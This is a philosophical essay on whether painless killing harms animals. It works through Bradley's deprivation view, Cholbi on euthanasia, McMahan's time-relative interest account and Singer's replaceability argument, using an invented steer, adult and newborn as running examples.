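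Bradley accepts the ranking. He thinks death is worse the earlier it comes, and so worse for an infant than for an adult. This is easier to believe if we remember that he means worse only for the victim. An adult's death may also harm a partner or children, and we may be counting their losses when we judge it worse. In our example nobody is left to mourn, but our reactions to it may still reflect the ordinary case. That would explain the reaction without showing that it is mistaken, and many people will still find the ranking wrong on reflection.

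*Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013) discusses a further objection from McMahan. If dying the moment after one comes into existence is a grievous harm, then it would seem profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die at once. McMahan doesn't think it is. Bradley replies that it isn't always important to prevent great harms. This makes sense if death is bad only because of the life it takes away. Preventing the conception would also prevent the death, but nobody would get the 2,400 units, which we could secure only by letting the child live. Likewise, the farmer could avoid the steer's loss of 180 units by never breeding it, but this would not give it any good days.

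Those who can't accept Bradley's ranking can follow McMahan, who discounts the newborn's loss because the newborn has only weak psychological ties to its future. The same discount also reduces the steer's loss.

### Losing a good and failing to get one

*Good to die*, a reply to Feldman, raises a different doubt by arguing that death is almost always good for the one who dies, though often less good than not dying. Part of this is easy to agree with, because something can be less good for you than the alternative without being bad for you. Suppose a friend considers giving you £1,000 and decides against it. You have £1,000 less than you might have had, so on Feldman's subtraction the decision was bad for you by that amount, but few people would say that your friend has harmed you.

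A defender of this view can answer that people sometimes harm us by keeping us from getting something. Carruthers's lawyer harms you by stopping a legacy that was on its way to you, even though he leaves you no poorer than you were, whereas your friend only decides to keep what is his. The steer was likewise going to have a future, since it was healthy, had grass to eat and somewhere to live, and would have gone on living if the farmer had let it.

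This is a good reply, but it goes beyond the formula. You are £1,000 worse off than you might have been whether a lawyer cheats you out of the money or a friend changes his mind about giving it to you. The subtraction measures how much worse off someone is, but we also need to know how that happened before we can say that anybody has to justify it.

### The same comparison in favour of killing

Pet owners deciding whether to put an animal down have to compare the life it will have had if it dies now with the life it will have had if it dies later. Cholbi (2017), in *The Euthanasia of Companion Animals*, imagines a twelve-year-old dog called Ridge who has cancer. If Ridge still has good time ahead, death now would harm him, but if his remaining time will be bad, waiting will make his life worse on the whole. Between these cases there is a point at which more life would neither benefit nor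 harm him, and Cholbi calls a life that ends there the animal's optimum life span.

Other things matter besides pain and pleasure. Dogs are more sociable than cats, so an illness that stops a dog playing with other dogs harms it more than the same illness would harm a cat. An illness that ruins the life of an adventurous outdoor cat might hardly bother a lap cat.

Cholbi mentions a different account of harm, Seana Shiffrin's, on which a person is harmed when her circumstances are so at odds with her will that she can't identify with the main parts of her life. He thinks that even sophisticated animals probably lack the self-understanding this requires, so the comparative account is a better guide for animals, even if it has faults when applied to people. This seems right, because if only creatures that can endorse their lives could be harmed, nobody could harm a dog by beating it.

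Cholbi concludes that euthanasia is never optional. An owner wrongs a pet by killing it before it reaches its optimum life span. Once it has reached that point, she has a duty to have it put down, and if she keeps it alive because she can't bear to part with it, she is using it merely as a means. Cholbi doesn't expect owners to find the exact day, and he allows them to consider the cost of treatment.

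By this standard, the farmer kills the steer about eighteen years too early. But Cholbi is writing about companion animals, among which he includes some working animals, and he suggests that we have duties to them because we choose to take them on and so make them dependent on us. The farmer has also made the steer dependent on him. However, Mund observes that pet owners, unlike farmers who breed animals for slaughter, implicitly agree to look after an animal for much of its natural life.

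Cholbi's remarks about shelters are relevant to the farmer who threatens to abandon his steer. In a crowded shelter without enough food or medical care, more life stops benefiting a dog much sooner, so the staff may have to kill it younger. The staff are responding to a shortage of homes that other people created, while the farmer would himself create the bad future he offers as his excuse.

### From a loss to a wrong

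Bradley thinks that killing happy cows to make hamburgers is bad for the cows, but he says this doesn't prove that we must not eat hamburgers. His argument doesn't rule out that cows lack moral status, in which case the badness of their deaths would not matter morally.

So we need to add that the steer's loss matters for its own sake. Someone who objects to beating cattle already thinks that cattle matter, but may think that only their suffering matters. Sandøe and Christiansen call this the view that "only quality matters". They illustrate it with a healthy young dog whose owner has died and whom nobody else cares about. On this view, a vet may painlessly kill the dog, and there seems to be no reason to look for a new home for it. Someone who holds this view can accept that the steer loses 180 units but deny that this gives the farmer any reason to spare it.

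Even if the steer's loss counts, the pleasure people get from eating it may outweigh that loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the steer provides 1,000 meals, and that each gives someone 0.2 units more pleasure than a plate of lentils would. The total gain is 200 units, which is more than the steer loses, so a person who only adds up the good may approve of the killing. If each meal gives only 0.1 units of extra pleasure, the gain is 100 units, which is less than the steer loses, and the same person should oppose it. Mund cites the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who suggests that gourmet cooking with meat adds enough to human wellbeing to justify killing farm animals.

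Killing wrongs the steer only if the steer has a claim against being killed for benefits of this kind and the farmer owes it to the steer to respect that claim. Adding up benefits and harms isn't enough to settle this. Mund explicitly makes a similar assumption, that painlessly killing a typical farm animal wrongs it unless there is at least a moderately robust justification. The deprivation view makes this assumption easier to accept, because on that view the steer's complaint would be about losing future good.

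A large loss doesn't always mean that someone has been wronged. A shopkeeper ruined by a better rival hasn't been wronged, because his customers were always free to go elsewhere and the rival took nothing that belonged to him. A farmer who kills a steer, however, destroys the steer's own body, which it needs for every good it could have had. If he did this to a 40-year-old man, we would say that he had taken something the man had a right to keep. To say the same about the steer, we need a reason to think that its life belongs to it in the way that the man's life belongs to him.

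## McMahan's view that weak ties to the future shrink the loss

McMahan agrees that death is bad for the steer and the newborn mainly because it takes good life from them. But he thinks how bad it is for the victim depends both on the size of the loss and on how closely the victim is tied to the future it loses. The steer will probably remember little of today in ten years, and it has no plans that it will carry out by then. So McMahan thinks the contentment it would feel then matters less for the steer's sake now, even though it would be just as good when it came.

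McMahan set out this view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) and has defended it ever since. In the latest version, in *Are animals* (McMahan, 2025), the strength of a present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be when it came and how strong the psychological connections are between the individual now and itself at that time. An interest in this sense is a stake in something, so the steer can have an interest in next summer's grass without ever having thought about it. McMahan calls such interests time-relative because their strength depends on when we assess them.

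### What ties an individual to its future

The philosopher Derek Parfit denied the common assumption that we care about our own future in a special way because it will be ours. McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, explains why with Parfit's best-known case. A man's body is dying. His two identical triplet brothers have healthy bodies, but their upper brains no longer work. A surgeon puts one half of the dying man's upper brain into each brother's head, and both halves stay conscious throughout. People can survive the loss of half the upper brain, so if the surgeon had moved only one half, the man would have lived on in that brother's body. Instead, two people wake up, and he can't be both of them, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. But it would be strange for him to fear the operation as he fears death, since each of the two will have everything he could have hoped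 to keep.

Parfit concluded that identity is not what gives someone reason to care about a future person. The reason comes from the relations that normally make a later person the same as an earlier one. McMahan counts three:

- Psychological connections join a state of mind to a later one. An experience and the memory of it are connected in this way, and so are a desire and its later satisfaction or frustration. A belief or a trait of character that lasts is also a connection.
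- Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping connections. A woman of 70 may have forgotten being 10, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 10.
- Continuity of consciousness holds as long as the same brain keeps the capacity for consciousness, even if nothing else in the mind lasts.

The third comes from a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. Suppose you learn that over the next hour someone will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, even though the only connection between your mind now and the mind that suffers will be that they are the same mind.

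The ties to your future come in degrees, unlike identity, which is all or nothing. If these ties are what gives you reason to care about your future, you can have more reason to care about some parts of it than others, and some creatures can have more reason than others to care about their futures. In his 2002 book, McMahan measures the ties by how much of a mental life lasts, how rich it is, and how far its earlier and later states refer to one another (quoted in Millum 2015, *Age and Death*).

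Millum imagines a creature with almost no ties to its future. It feels pleasure and pain, but it remembers nothing, cannot conceive of a future, and has no lasting beliefs, desires or character. If it died and a similar creature came into existence, it is hard to see why that would matter to it. McMahan thinks some animals live entirely in the present, while others have ties of varying strength. On his view, the great apes' ties are among the strongest, but still far weaker than those of human adults. A later section considers where cattle belong.

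### The weighted losses

In its simplest form, the account multiplies the deprivation view's figure by a weight between 0 and 1:

Strength of the interest in living = good life lost × strength of the ties to it

McMahan gives no numbers. The weights below are invented, like everything else in the example.

| | Good life lost | Weight for ties | Interest in living on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 180 | 0.1 | 18 |
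| Adult human | 1,200 | 0.8 | 960 |
| Newborn human | 2,400 | 0.02 | 48 |

On the deprivation view, the newborn's death was twice as bad as the adult's, but after weighting each loss by the animal's ties to its future, the adult's death is twenty times as bad as the newborn's. This result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. The newborn's death would be worse only if its weight were above 0.4, half the adult's, and McMahan thinks a newborn's ties to its future are extremely weak.

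The ranking of the newborn and the steer is much less secure. If we give the steer a weight of 0.3, its interest in living comes to 54 units, which is more than the newborn's. If we give the two the same weight, the newborn has over thirteen times as much at stake, but only because it has so much more good life ahead, since the formula gives no extra weight to being human.

A single weight for the whole future is also too crude. Ties normally weaken with time, and McMahan says that for an animal with some ties to its future, losing a good year soon matters more than losing an equally good year later. So a fuller version gives each future year its own weight and adds up the results:

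Interest in living = (good in year 1 × weight for year 1) + (good in year 2 × weight for year 2) + …

Suppose the steer's coming year gets a weight of 0.6, and the weight falls by a third each year after that. The first year then contributes 6 units, the second 4 and the third about 2.7. All eighteen years again total about 18 units, but most of that now comes from the first few years.

One of McMahan's conditions for ideal benign carnivorism is that the animals live out a considerable part of their natural lifespan before anyone kills them. With a single weight of 0.1, a farmer who waits until the steer is fourteen takes only 6 units from it instead of 18. With separate weights, he still takes more than 16, assuming that the steer's ties are no weaker at fourteen than at two. If ties fade with time, waiting reduces the loss from the killing by less than it seems to, although the steer does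 get the extra years.

### Twenty diners

McMahan applied his account to benign carnivorism in 2008. He doesn't think animals have the rights that protect people, so he asks whose interests are stronger. He imagines an animal that would provide one meal each for twenty people, and weighs its interest in living against their interest in eating it.

The diners' interest in eating the animal is only the extra pleasure of a meal with meat over a meal of plants, since they would otherwise eat something else. McMahan thinks this extra pleasure is likely to be slight if people spend as much effort and money on the plants. It also lasts only for the few minutes they spend tasting the meat. He finds it unlikely that twenty people's slightly greater pleasure could outweigh several years of an animal's life, even when those years are heavily discounted for the animal's weak ties to its future.

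McMahan expects some readers to object that only an academic would be so dismissive of food, one of most people's great pleasures. But anyone who has lived with dogs or horses knows that animals love eating too, and an animal that wasn't killed would eat several times a day for years. So the more highly we rate the pleasure of a meal, the more the animal loses by being killed.

Suppose the extra pleasure is worth 0.001 units a meal. In our example a year of good human life is worth 30 units, so 0.001 units is worth about seventeen minutes of it. That seems generous for a few minutes of slightly better food. Twenty meals then come to 0.02 units, and the steer's interest in living is 18 units, or 900 times as much.

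But a steer feeds far more than twenty people. If it yields 225 kilograms of beef, it provides 1,500 portions of 150 grams, and the extra pleasure comes to 1.5 units. The steer's interest is then only twelve times as strong as the diners'. McMahan's claim that the animals' interest would "decisively outweigh" the diners' is easier to accept for a chicken, which yields only a few meals, than for a steer.

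The verdict would change in the diners' favor if each meal were worth more than 0.012 extra units, or about three and a half hours of good human life. That seems a lot for the difference between beef and lentils. (The 0.2 units a meal used earlier, to illustrate a pleasure large enough to outweigh the steer's whole loss, would be worth nearly two and a half days.) The verdict would also change if the weight given to the steer's future were below about 0.008, which it might be if cattle live almost wholly in the present, or if the steer had less than eighteen months to live anyway. With a separate weight for each year, the eighteen-month threshold falls to three months, because the coming year counts for so much.

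Changes that are each too small to tip the balance alone can together make the diners' interest greater than the steer's. If the steer gets 5 units of good a year instead of 10, its ties to its future have a weight of 0.03, and each meal is worth 0.002 units, then the steer's interest comes to 2.7 and the diners' to 3.

Moral status may matter even more. McMahan believes it comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities. In his 2015 chapter he supposes, purely for illustration, that an animal's suffering counts for a tenth as much as a person's. If we apply the same fraction to the steer's interest in living, we get 1.8 units against 1.5, which is hardly decisive. McMahan could reply that we have already allowed for the steer's simpler mind by giving it fewer units a year and a low weight for its ties, so taking off nine-tenths of what remains would count the same facts twice. That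 is fair, but he treats moral status as a separate consideration, so he needs to say how much difference it makes here.

### Whether weak ties should shrink a loss

According to Millum, David DeGrazia, another philosopher who favours the account, thinks the main reason to adopt it is that it explains our judgments about early deaths. This makes the support for discounting the steer's loss rather indirect. Hardly anyone starts with a firm view about whether a cow loses more by dying at two than at twelve. We apply the discount to cattle because it seems to give the right results for humans at the beginning of life.

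Williams's case gives the discount only limited support. If you still have good reason to be terrified when only continuity of consciousness links you to the torture victim, then losing the other ties hasn't reduced your concern much. McMahan answers that this one tie is enough for concern about extreme suffering in the immediate future, but gives much weaker reason, or none, to care about benefits, especially distant ones.

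This seems right for benefits. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan imagines a treatment for a fatal disease that would cause total, permanent amnesia and transform the patient's character. Most of us would not want it nearly as much as an ordinary cure, even if the person who left the hospital would be happy for forty years. But if ties matter so much for good things and so little for bad ones, we need to know why. The reason becomes important when we compare an animal's death with its future pain, as a later section does.

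The philosopher John Broome argues that McMahan's account leads to contradictions. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan discusses Broome's example of lives with up to three periods. The life (1, −1, 4) has 1 unit of good in the first period, 1 unit of bad in the second and 4 units of good in the third. Its total of 4 makes it better than (1, 1, 1), whose total is 3, and that life is better than (1), which ends after the first period. Now suppose that at the end of the first period the individual has strong ties to the second but very weak ties to the third. If the weight for the third period is less than a quarter, the 4 units of good count for less than the 1 unit of bad, and it is in the individual's interest to die. So (1) also appears to be better than (1, −1, 4), which makes the ranking circular.

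McMahan replies that the first two judgments are about which life is better as a whole, while the third is about what is in someone's interest at a particular moment. These can differ, so the three judgments don't contradict each other.

But then both figures for the steer are correct. Its life as a whole is 180 units worse because the farmer killed it, and its interest in living was only 18 units strong when he did. McMahan has to show that the farmer should go by the smaller number. One of his arguments compares two ways of adding twenty years of life. We can save a stranger of 60, who will then live to 80, or we can ensure that a person who will live to 80 comes into existence instead of a different person who would die at 60. Most people would say that there is more reason to save the stranger. McMahan explains this by saying that the stranger has a strong interest in living on, while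 nobody has an interest in being the person who comes into existence.

The deprivation view can explain this too. If we let the stranger die, his life will be twenty years shorter than it might have been, but if we let the shorter-lived person come into existence, nobody's life is cut short. The case is good evidence that it matters whether an outcome is worse for someone, but it doesn't show whether to measure how much worse by 180 or by 18. McMahan has to rely on his judgments about the very young to settle that.

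### Newborns again

Many people will find the newborn's 48 units as hard to accept as the deprivation view's 2,400. On these weights, killing a newborn frustrates an interest less than three times as strong as a steer's. McMahan accepts that the newborn's interest is very weak. In the 2025 article he says that frustrating it gives us a reason not to kill the newborn, and that this reason is of the same type as one of our strong reasons not to kill an adult but is not itself strong.

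McMahan doesn't think that killing a person is always wrong in proportion to the interests it frustrates. It would be seriously wrong to kill a man who had one day left to live and would spend it in bed, though he would have little to lose. McMahan explains this by the respect we owe the man as an autonomous person. A newborn isn't autonomous, so this explanation doesn't apply to killing one. McMahan does think there are constraints against killing, but their strength depends on the victim's moral status, which depends on psychological capacities. He says that a newborn's status is low.

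McMahan asks people who think that a fetus has a high moral status to explain why adult mammals lack it, since many of these animals have more developed minds than a fetus. One could ask the same about a newborn. This is a good question for anyone who eats beef, but someone who is certain that killing a newborn is a grave wrong may answer that cattle must have a higher moral status than we thought.

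Both McMahan and Millum support the discount by pointing to how people treat miscarriage. Millum accepts Bradley's point that preventing someone's existence doesn't give him any of the life he would lose, but research to prevent miscarriages would give the fetus its life. The United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with fewer than 2.5 million other deaths. If each fetus lost more than an adult does, this research ought to be an enormous priority. Yet it gets very little public money, even though many people believe that we begin to exist at conception.

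This does suggest that few people really believe that the earliest deaths are the worst. But it shows less about newborns. Most of these miscarriages happen in the first weeks of pregnancy, and McMahan himself thinks that we don't begin to exist until the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably towards the 28th week. On his view, most of these miscarriages have no victim, and a defender of the deprivation view can say the same. Hospitals go to great lengths to save premature babies, although that may be partly for the parents' sake.

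Weak ties to the future need not shrink a child's loss for long. Millum argues that a normal five-year-old already meets the conditions for a full interest in the future. Children of that age have permanent memories, close friends and a grasp of past and future, and may have interests that will last all their lives. McMahan has put the age at which death is worst somewhat later, but he allows that this age may be before adolescence.

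Broome suggests a different way to resist the discount. He says that, looking back from the present, dying in infancy would have been a great loss to him. McMahan answers that this backward-looking interest can never be frustrated, because the adult who has it exists only if the infant survived. Besides, Broome can be just as glad that his parents conceived him, so if being glad afterwards gave us a reason against killing infants, it would also give us a reason against contraception.

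Campbell's objection is harder to answer. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* presents it using two newborns, Alex and Ben, and three possible outcomes.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex dies at | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ben dies at | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If we can choose only between X and Y, we should choose Y, because it gives Alex thirty years and takes nothing from Ben. Between Y and Z, we can either give Ben his eighty years or save Alex from dying at thirty, and anyone who would save a young adult before a newborn should choose Z, which saves Alex. Between Z and X, we can save only one of two newborns, and we should choose X, where the survivor lives ten years longer. So Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z.

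McMahan accepts the circle and says it is harmless because the same years can matter more in one comparison than in another. When the alternative is that Alex dies at thirty, the forty years after that matter a great deal, since at thirty he would have a strong interest in them. When the alternative is that he dies at birth, all seventy years matter much less. With all three outcomes available, McMahan thinks there is a strong case for Y. But he would choose Z over Y if X were not available so, oddly, whether we should pick Y depends on whether X, which is worse than Y, is also available. The deprivation view avoids this result by counting years of life, which total 110 in Y, 80 in X and 70 in Z whichever outcomes are available. But it implies that we should save the newborn Ben rather than the thirty-year-old Alex, which McMahan would find harder to believe than the circle.

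### Interests that the steer would have had later

If the farmer spares the steer, at ten years old it will have a strong interest in the grass in front of it. The figure of 18 leaves this interest out because it measures only the steer's interests at the moment of death. But McMahan cannot simply ignore later interests. Giving a fetus a drug that will make it ill only as an adult would frustrate hardly any interest the fetus has now, yet it would still be wrong. His original explanation was that the adult will have strong interests in not being ill. Killing the fetus is different because those interests then never arise.

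Millum argues that when a choice decides whether someone goes on living, we should assess both possible futures from the same point of view. Suppose we can save a newborn's life, but only by leaving her with a disability that makes each of her eighty years half as good. If we discount her death to a quarter because of her weak ties to the future, she loses the equivalent of 20 healthy years by dying and 40 through the disability. Comparing these figures would wrongly favor letting her die, because only the first loss has been discounted. From the newborn's point of view, the loss from the disability is 10 healthy years, which is less than 20, so we should save her. Dossena (2024), in *O dano da morte*, also thinks the account can meet its proposed counterexamples, provided that we count certain interests an individual will have in the future.

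Under this rule, the steer's later interests don't count if the farmer kills it, because killing it prevents them from arising. Nils Holtug and Hilary Greaves have suggested that this makes McMahan's view "actualist", meaning that it counts only interests that exist at some time. Such a rule gives the farmer very little guidance, because the interests that end up counting tend to support whichever choice he makes. If he spares the steer, it will have strong interests in its life at three, at ten and at nineteen, and he will have served them all. If he kills it, those interests never exist, and he will have frustrated only a weak one.

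McMahan agrees that actualism is untenable and says he has never held it. He grants that an interest can matter even if its existence depends on what we choose. For example, we have a strong reason not to conceive a child whose life would be nothing but suffering, although the child will have an interest in avoiding that suffering only if we do conceive it. But if the steer's possible interests in its later years counted in full, we would be back at 180 units, despite the discount. So he thinks that when nobody yet has a stake in them, possible interests in avoiding suffering give us reasons to act, while possible interests in having benefits give us weaker reasons or none. Most people likewise think that we must not create a miserable child but needn't create a happy one.

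McMahan argues that when an animal has no ties to its future, its going on living is much like a new animal's coming into existence. His discounting of the steer's loss therefore depends on a view about creating new lives as well as a view about memory and intention. People who think an existing steer has a claim to its future that a merely possible steer lacks will reject the comparison. Accepting it raises the question of why one steer couldn't simply replace another, which the next section discusses.

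McMahan has also given up part of his explanation of why it is wrong to injure a fetus. In his 2023 essay, a pregnant woman ignores advice that would have protected her child from spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Because of the condition, the child grows up to have a different career, husband, children and friends from those she would otherwise have had. As an adult she cares about these people and not about strangers she might have loved, so her life serves her actual interests better than a healthy life would have. McMahan still thinks that the mother acted wrongly, but he can no longer say that she frustrated her daughter's later interests on balance. He concedes that his account has trouble explaining why most people think it worse to injure a child in this way than to have a less healthy child instead of a different, healthier one. The deprivation view can explain the difference,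 because the injured daughter's life as a whole is worse than it would have been.

McMahan now prefers the version on which possible benefits give us some reason to act, though a weaker one than benefits in which somebody already has an interest. He is unsure whether to add this reason to the one that comes from an animal's present interest. If we should add it, and possible benefits count for a tenth of their full value, the steer's total rises by 18 units to 36. The adult's total is then 1,080 and the newborn's 288, so the adult's death is still much worse. The newborn's death would be worse only if possible benefits counted for more than about three-quarters of their full value. The diners still have 1.5 units, so the steer's total is now twenty-four times theirs.

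## Singer's argument that one animal can replace another

So far we have weighed the steer's loss only against the pleasure of the people who eat it. But a farmer who kills one steer usually raises another, which will enjoy the grass as much as the first did. Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose book *Animal Liberation* (1975) helped start the modern animal movement, has argued that for some animals the new life makes up for the death.

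He set out the argument in *Practical Ethics*, a textbook that appeared in 1979 and that he revised in 1993 and 2011. It is about animals that are conscious but not self-conscious. They feel pleasure and pain but don't think of themselves as having a past or a future. McMahan restates the argument in roughly these steps:

1. An animal that has no idea of its own future can't want to go on living, so a painless death frustrates no such desire.
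2. The killing does prevent the pleasure the animal would have had. This loss is impersonal, which means that it is bad because the world contains less pleasure, whoever would have felt it.
3. Creating another animal that will have at least as much pleasure is good in the same impersonal way.
4. So if the second animal replaces the first, the world contains at least as much value as it would have done.
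5. So it can be permissible to kill the first animal painlessly.

In *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) compares such animals to vessels. It doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. He adds that we shouldn't take the comparison too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a precious liquid, can't exist apart from a creature that feels it.

Singer supports step 2 with a comparison to sleep. A merely conscious animal falls asleep with no expectations about what will happen when it wakes, and it wakes with no awareness of having existed before. Suppose someone kills a group of these animals while they sleep and creates the same number of new ones. Singer says that from the animals' perspective, this is no different from going to sleep and waking up. The steer in our example dies in its sleep, so the comparison fits it well if it is merely conscious.

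David Sztybel, commenting on the chapter, objected that a sleeping animal misses only a few hours of good life, while a dead one misses all the rest. Singer replied that he wasn't sure such an animal has an interest in continued life, at least in any sense in which a merely possible animal doesn't have an interest in coming into existence. Someone who holds the deprivation view will say the two obviously differ, because the steer's life is 180 units worse than it would have been, while a calf that is never conceived has no life that could go worse.

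But Singer could accept that the steer loses 180 units and still defend replacement, because utilitarians generally let one individual's gain make up for another's loss. However, he can't give up step 3, the claim that the pleasure of an animal that may never exist counts in favour of creating it.

### Whose pleasure counts

*Killing happy animals* (Višak, 2011) distinguishes two utilitarian positions on whose welfare counts. The total view includes the welfare of every actual and possible being. The prior-existence view includes only the welfare of beings that already exist or will exist whatever we choose.

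The difference is easier to see in a case without the neighbour, where the farmer has room for only one animal. He can keep the steer for its remaining eighteen years, or he can kill it and raise nine other steers, one after another, killing each at the age of two.

| | Keep the steer | Kill it and raise nine others |
|---|---|---|
| Good in the steer's remaining life | 180 | 0 |
| Good in the nine new lives | 0 | 9 × 20 = 180 |
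| Sum on the total view | 180 | 180 |
| Sum on the prior-existence view | 180 | 0 |

On the total view the two plans are equally good for cattle, so even a slight preference for beef justifies the killing. On the prior-existence view the nine new steers don't count, because they will exist only if the farmer kills the first one. The killing then causes a loss of 180 units, which only benefits to the diners could make up for. So Singer's argument depends on the total view, or something close to it.

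The total view has consequences that few farmers would welcome. The philosopher R. G. Frey pointed out in his comments on Singer's chapter that if the new steers would enjoy 11 units a year instead of 10, for a total of 198, the farmer would seem to have a duty to kill the steer. Singer observes that if it is good to create happy life, the best world presumably holds as many happy beings as it can. That might mean getting rid of almost all humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals. Someone can avoid this conclusion by saying that happy people are better than happy mice, but this view would favor growing plants over raising animals, because land supports more people that way unless it is suitable only for pasture.

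### The new life has to depend on the killing

In our original example, a neighbour with spare pasture would have taken the steer, so the farmer could have sent it next door and raised the nine others in his own field. That would have produced 360 units, while killing the steer and raising the others produces 180. The new steers don't make up for the killing, because he could have raised them without killing the first one.

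In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel gives the example of a lynx that escaped from an animal park in Wales and was shot dead in November 2017. Miguel imagines that a new lynx was born at the park immediately afterwards and had a life as good as the rest of the dead lynx's life would have been. The birth would not excuse the shooting, because the new lynx would have been born anyway.

The farmer has a better case if he needs the money from the beef to buy the next calf, or if the neighbour would otherwise use the spare grass for a calf of his own. Something like this is probably true on most farms, because land and money are limited. A full pasture has no room for new calves until some of the older animals are removed.

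Miguel thinks the argument fails even then. Killing a steer doesn't by itself produce a calf, because someone also has to breed, feed and look after the calf. Miguel proposes that the consequences of a series of actions are not consequences of any single action in the series. If so, the calf's happy life is not a consequence of the killing, and a utilitarian who judges an act by its consequences can't count that life in the killing's favour.

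Miguel gives independent reasons for this restriction. Suppose you save somebody's life, and a third person has decided to kill someone if your rescue succeeds. It would be odd if this made your rescue wrong. The restriction may also help with the familiar worry that utilitarians never know what to do because they can't know the remote effects of their acts. If you spare a pregnant woman and her descendant becomes a terrible dictator, his crimes are consequences of his actions as well as yours, so you needn't consider them. A farmer couldn't avoid the restriction by building a machine that kills a steer and raises a calf when he presses a button, because setting up the machine would itself be one of the actions.

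The rescue case is persuasive because another person freely chooses to commit the murder. It is harder to believe that we should ignore our own later acts. Sowing a field feeds nobody unless someone harvests the crop, so under Miguel's restriction the harvest couldn't count in favour of sowing. The pleasure of eating the steer couldn't count in favour of killing it either, because someone has to butcher and cook it first.

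A utilitarian can avoid these results by judging the farmer's whole plan. Miguel accepts that such a view may permit replacement, but says its defenders would need to explain how a plan's value affects whether the acts within it are right, since one wrong act might make the whole plan wrong. That is a fair demand, but a farmer who regularly breeds, feeds and kills animals and then breeds more seems to be carrying out a single plan, and it would be strange if a utilitarian had no view on it.

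### Why count lives that may never begin

It would be simpler to adopt the prior-existence view, and Singer at first held something like it. According to Delon, Singer agreed in the 1975 edition of *Animal Liberation* with the early animal-rights writer Henry Salt that it makes no sense to compare existing with never having existed. Singer changed his mind while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of Derek Parfit.

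One of Singer's reasons was that it seems wrong to bring a miserable being into existence. The prior-existence view has trouble explaining this, because that being exists only as a result of the choice. But if its misery would count against creating it, Singer says it is hard to explain why happiness wouldn't count in favour of creating a happy being.

His other reason comes from a case of Parfit's. A woman is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. She can cure it by taking a pill. Another woman is about to conceive, and her doctor tells her that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, but that if she waits, her child will be healthy. The first woman doesn't take the pill, and the second doesn't wait. Singer thinks that they act equally wrongly,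 although only the first harms her child, because the second would have had a different child if she had waited. To explain what the second woman did wrong, we apparently have to consider the good life of a child who will never exist.

Singer thinks the same is true of climate change. Continuing to burn fossil fuels will affect who meets and has children together, so the people living in later centuries will be different from those who would have lived if we had stopped. They couldn't say that we made them worse off. But we still seem to act wrongly if we leave them with much worse lives than other people would have had.

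McMahan agrees that these cases are a problem for the prior-existence view, but he denies that they support replacement. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, and chooses only which child it will be. Parfit called decisions like this "Same Number Choices". A farmer who replaces a steer, by contrast, causes an extra animal to exist.

McMahan shows why this matters by changing the earlier choice, which was between saving a 60-year-old and having a longer-lived person exist instead of a shorter-lived one. Parfit, unlike McMahan, thought those two options were equally important. In the new choice, we can either save a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, or create an additional person who will live to 60. Each option provides sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create someone as to save the 20-year-old. McMahan notes that Parfit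 never said we do.

He also points out that Singer can't easily rely on Parfit here. Parfit held that benefiting an existing person is no more important than having a better-off person exist instead of a worse-off one. But Singer's explanation of why persons can't be replaced implies that benefiting the existing person is more important, at least when that person wants the benefit.

So Parfit's cases leave room for a view between the two in Višak's dissertation, on which it could matter which child the second woman has, but a new steer would still not make up for the loss of an old one. Višak defends a view of this sort in a later chapter, *Do utilitarians need to accept the replaceability argument?* (2016). Sebo reports that the view is called "saturating-counterpart person-affecting utilitarianism".

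The basic idea is to judge outcomes by how much better or worse they are for individuals, but to pair as many individuals as possible in one outcome with individuals in the other. We can pair the second woman's actual child with the healthy child she could have had, and the actual child does worse than its counterpart. If the farmer replaces the steer, however, we pair the steer with itself, and it is 180 units worse off. The new animals have no counterparts in the outcome where the steer lives, so their good lives don't cancel its loss.

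Višak's position depends partly on the claim that a being that never exists has no welfare, so nobody is better off for existing than for never having existed. Delon describes this claim as common among critics of replacement. According to Sebo, however, Nils Holtug argues in the same 2015 collection that we can compare existence with non-existence and that an individual can benefit from coming into existence. If he is right, each new steer gets a benefit worth 20 units, and someone who cares only about benefits to individuals can't simply ignore it.

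This resembles the dispute over whether the dead have zero wellbeing or none at all. But a dead steer has had a life, which we can compare with the longer one it would have had, whereas a calf that never exists has no life to compare. Even if Holtug is right that creating a calf benefits it, no calf is worse off if the farmer doesn't create one, so we can still say that this benefit matters less than the steer's loss.

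Shelly Kagan thinks utilitarians should accept replacement anyway. According to Sebo, Kagan prefers the total view because it treats pleasure and pain alike and counts everyone who will or might exist, and because he finds the alternatives less plausible all things considered. He thinks we should accept the consequence that certain animals are replaceable. He also thinks preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy as many desires as possible, can accept replacement for animals without accepting it for persons.

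### Why persons might be different

Singer tried for more than thirty years to explain this difference. He uses "persons" to mean self-conscious individuals of any species, so a chimpanzee might be a person, but a newborn human is not. McMahan says that by 1985 at the latest, Singer had accepted that if an animal is replaceable, so is a human at a similar mental level. According to McMahan, people vilified Singer for this claim about newborns more than for anything he said about animals.

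Suppose we could clone every child and alter the clones so that their minds never developed beyond an infant's. We could raise them happily and kill them painlessly when the originals needed organs, and the money from the organs could pay for more clones. Singer says it is hard to see how anyone could use replacement to defend eating meat without also defending this practice, unless they favour humans simply for being human. The newborn in our example would have had 2,400 units of good life, and so would another healthy child. If nobody mourns the newborn, and the other child would not otherwise exist, Singer's argument allows us to replace the newborn with the other child.

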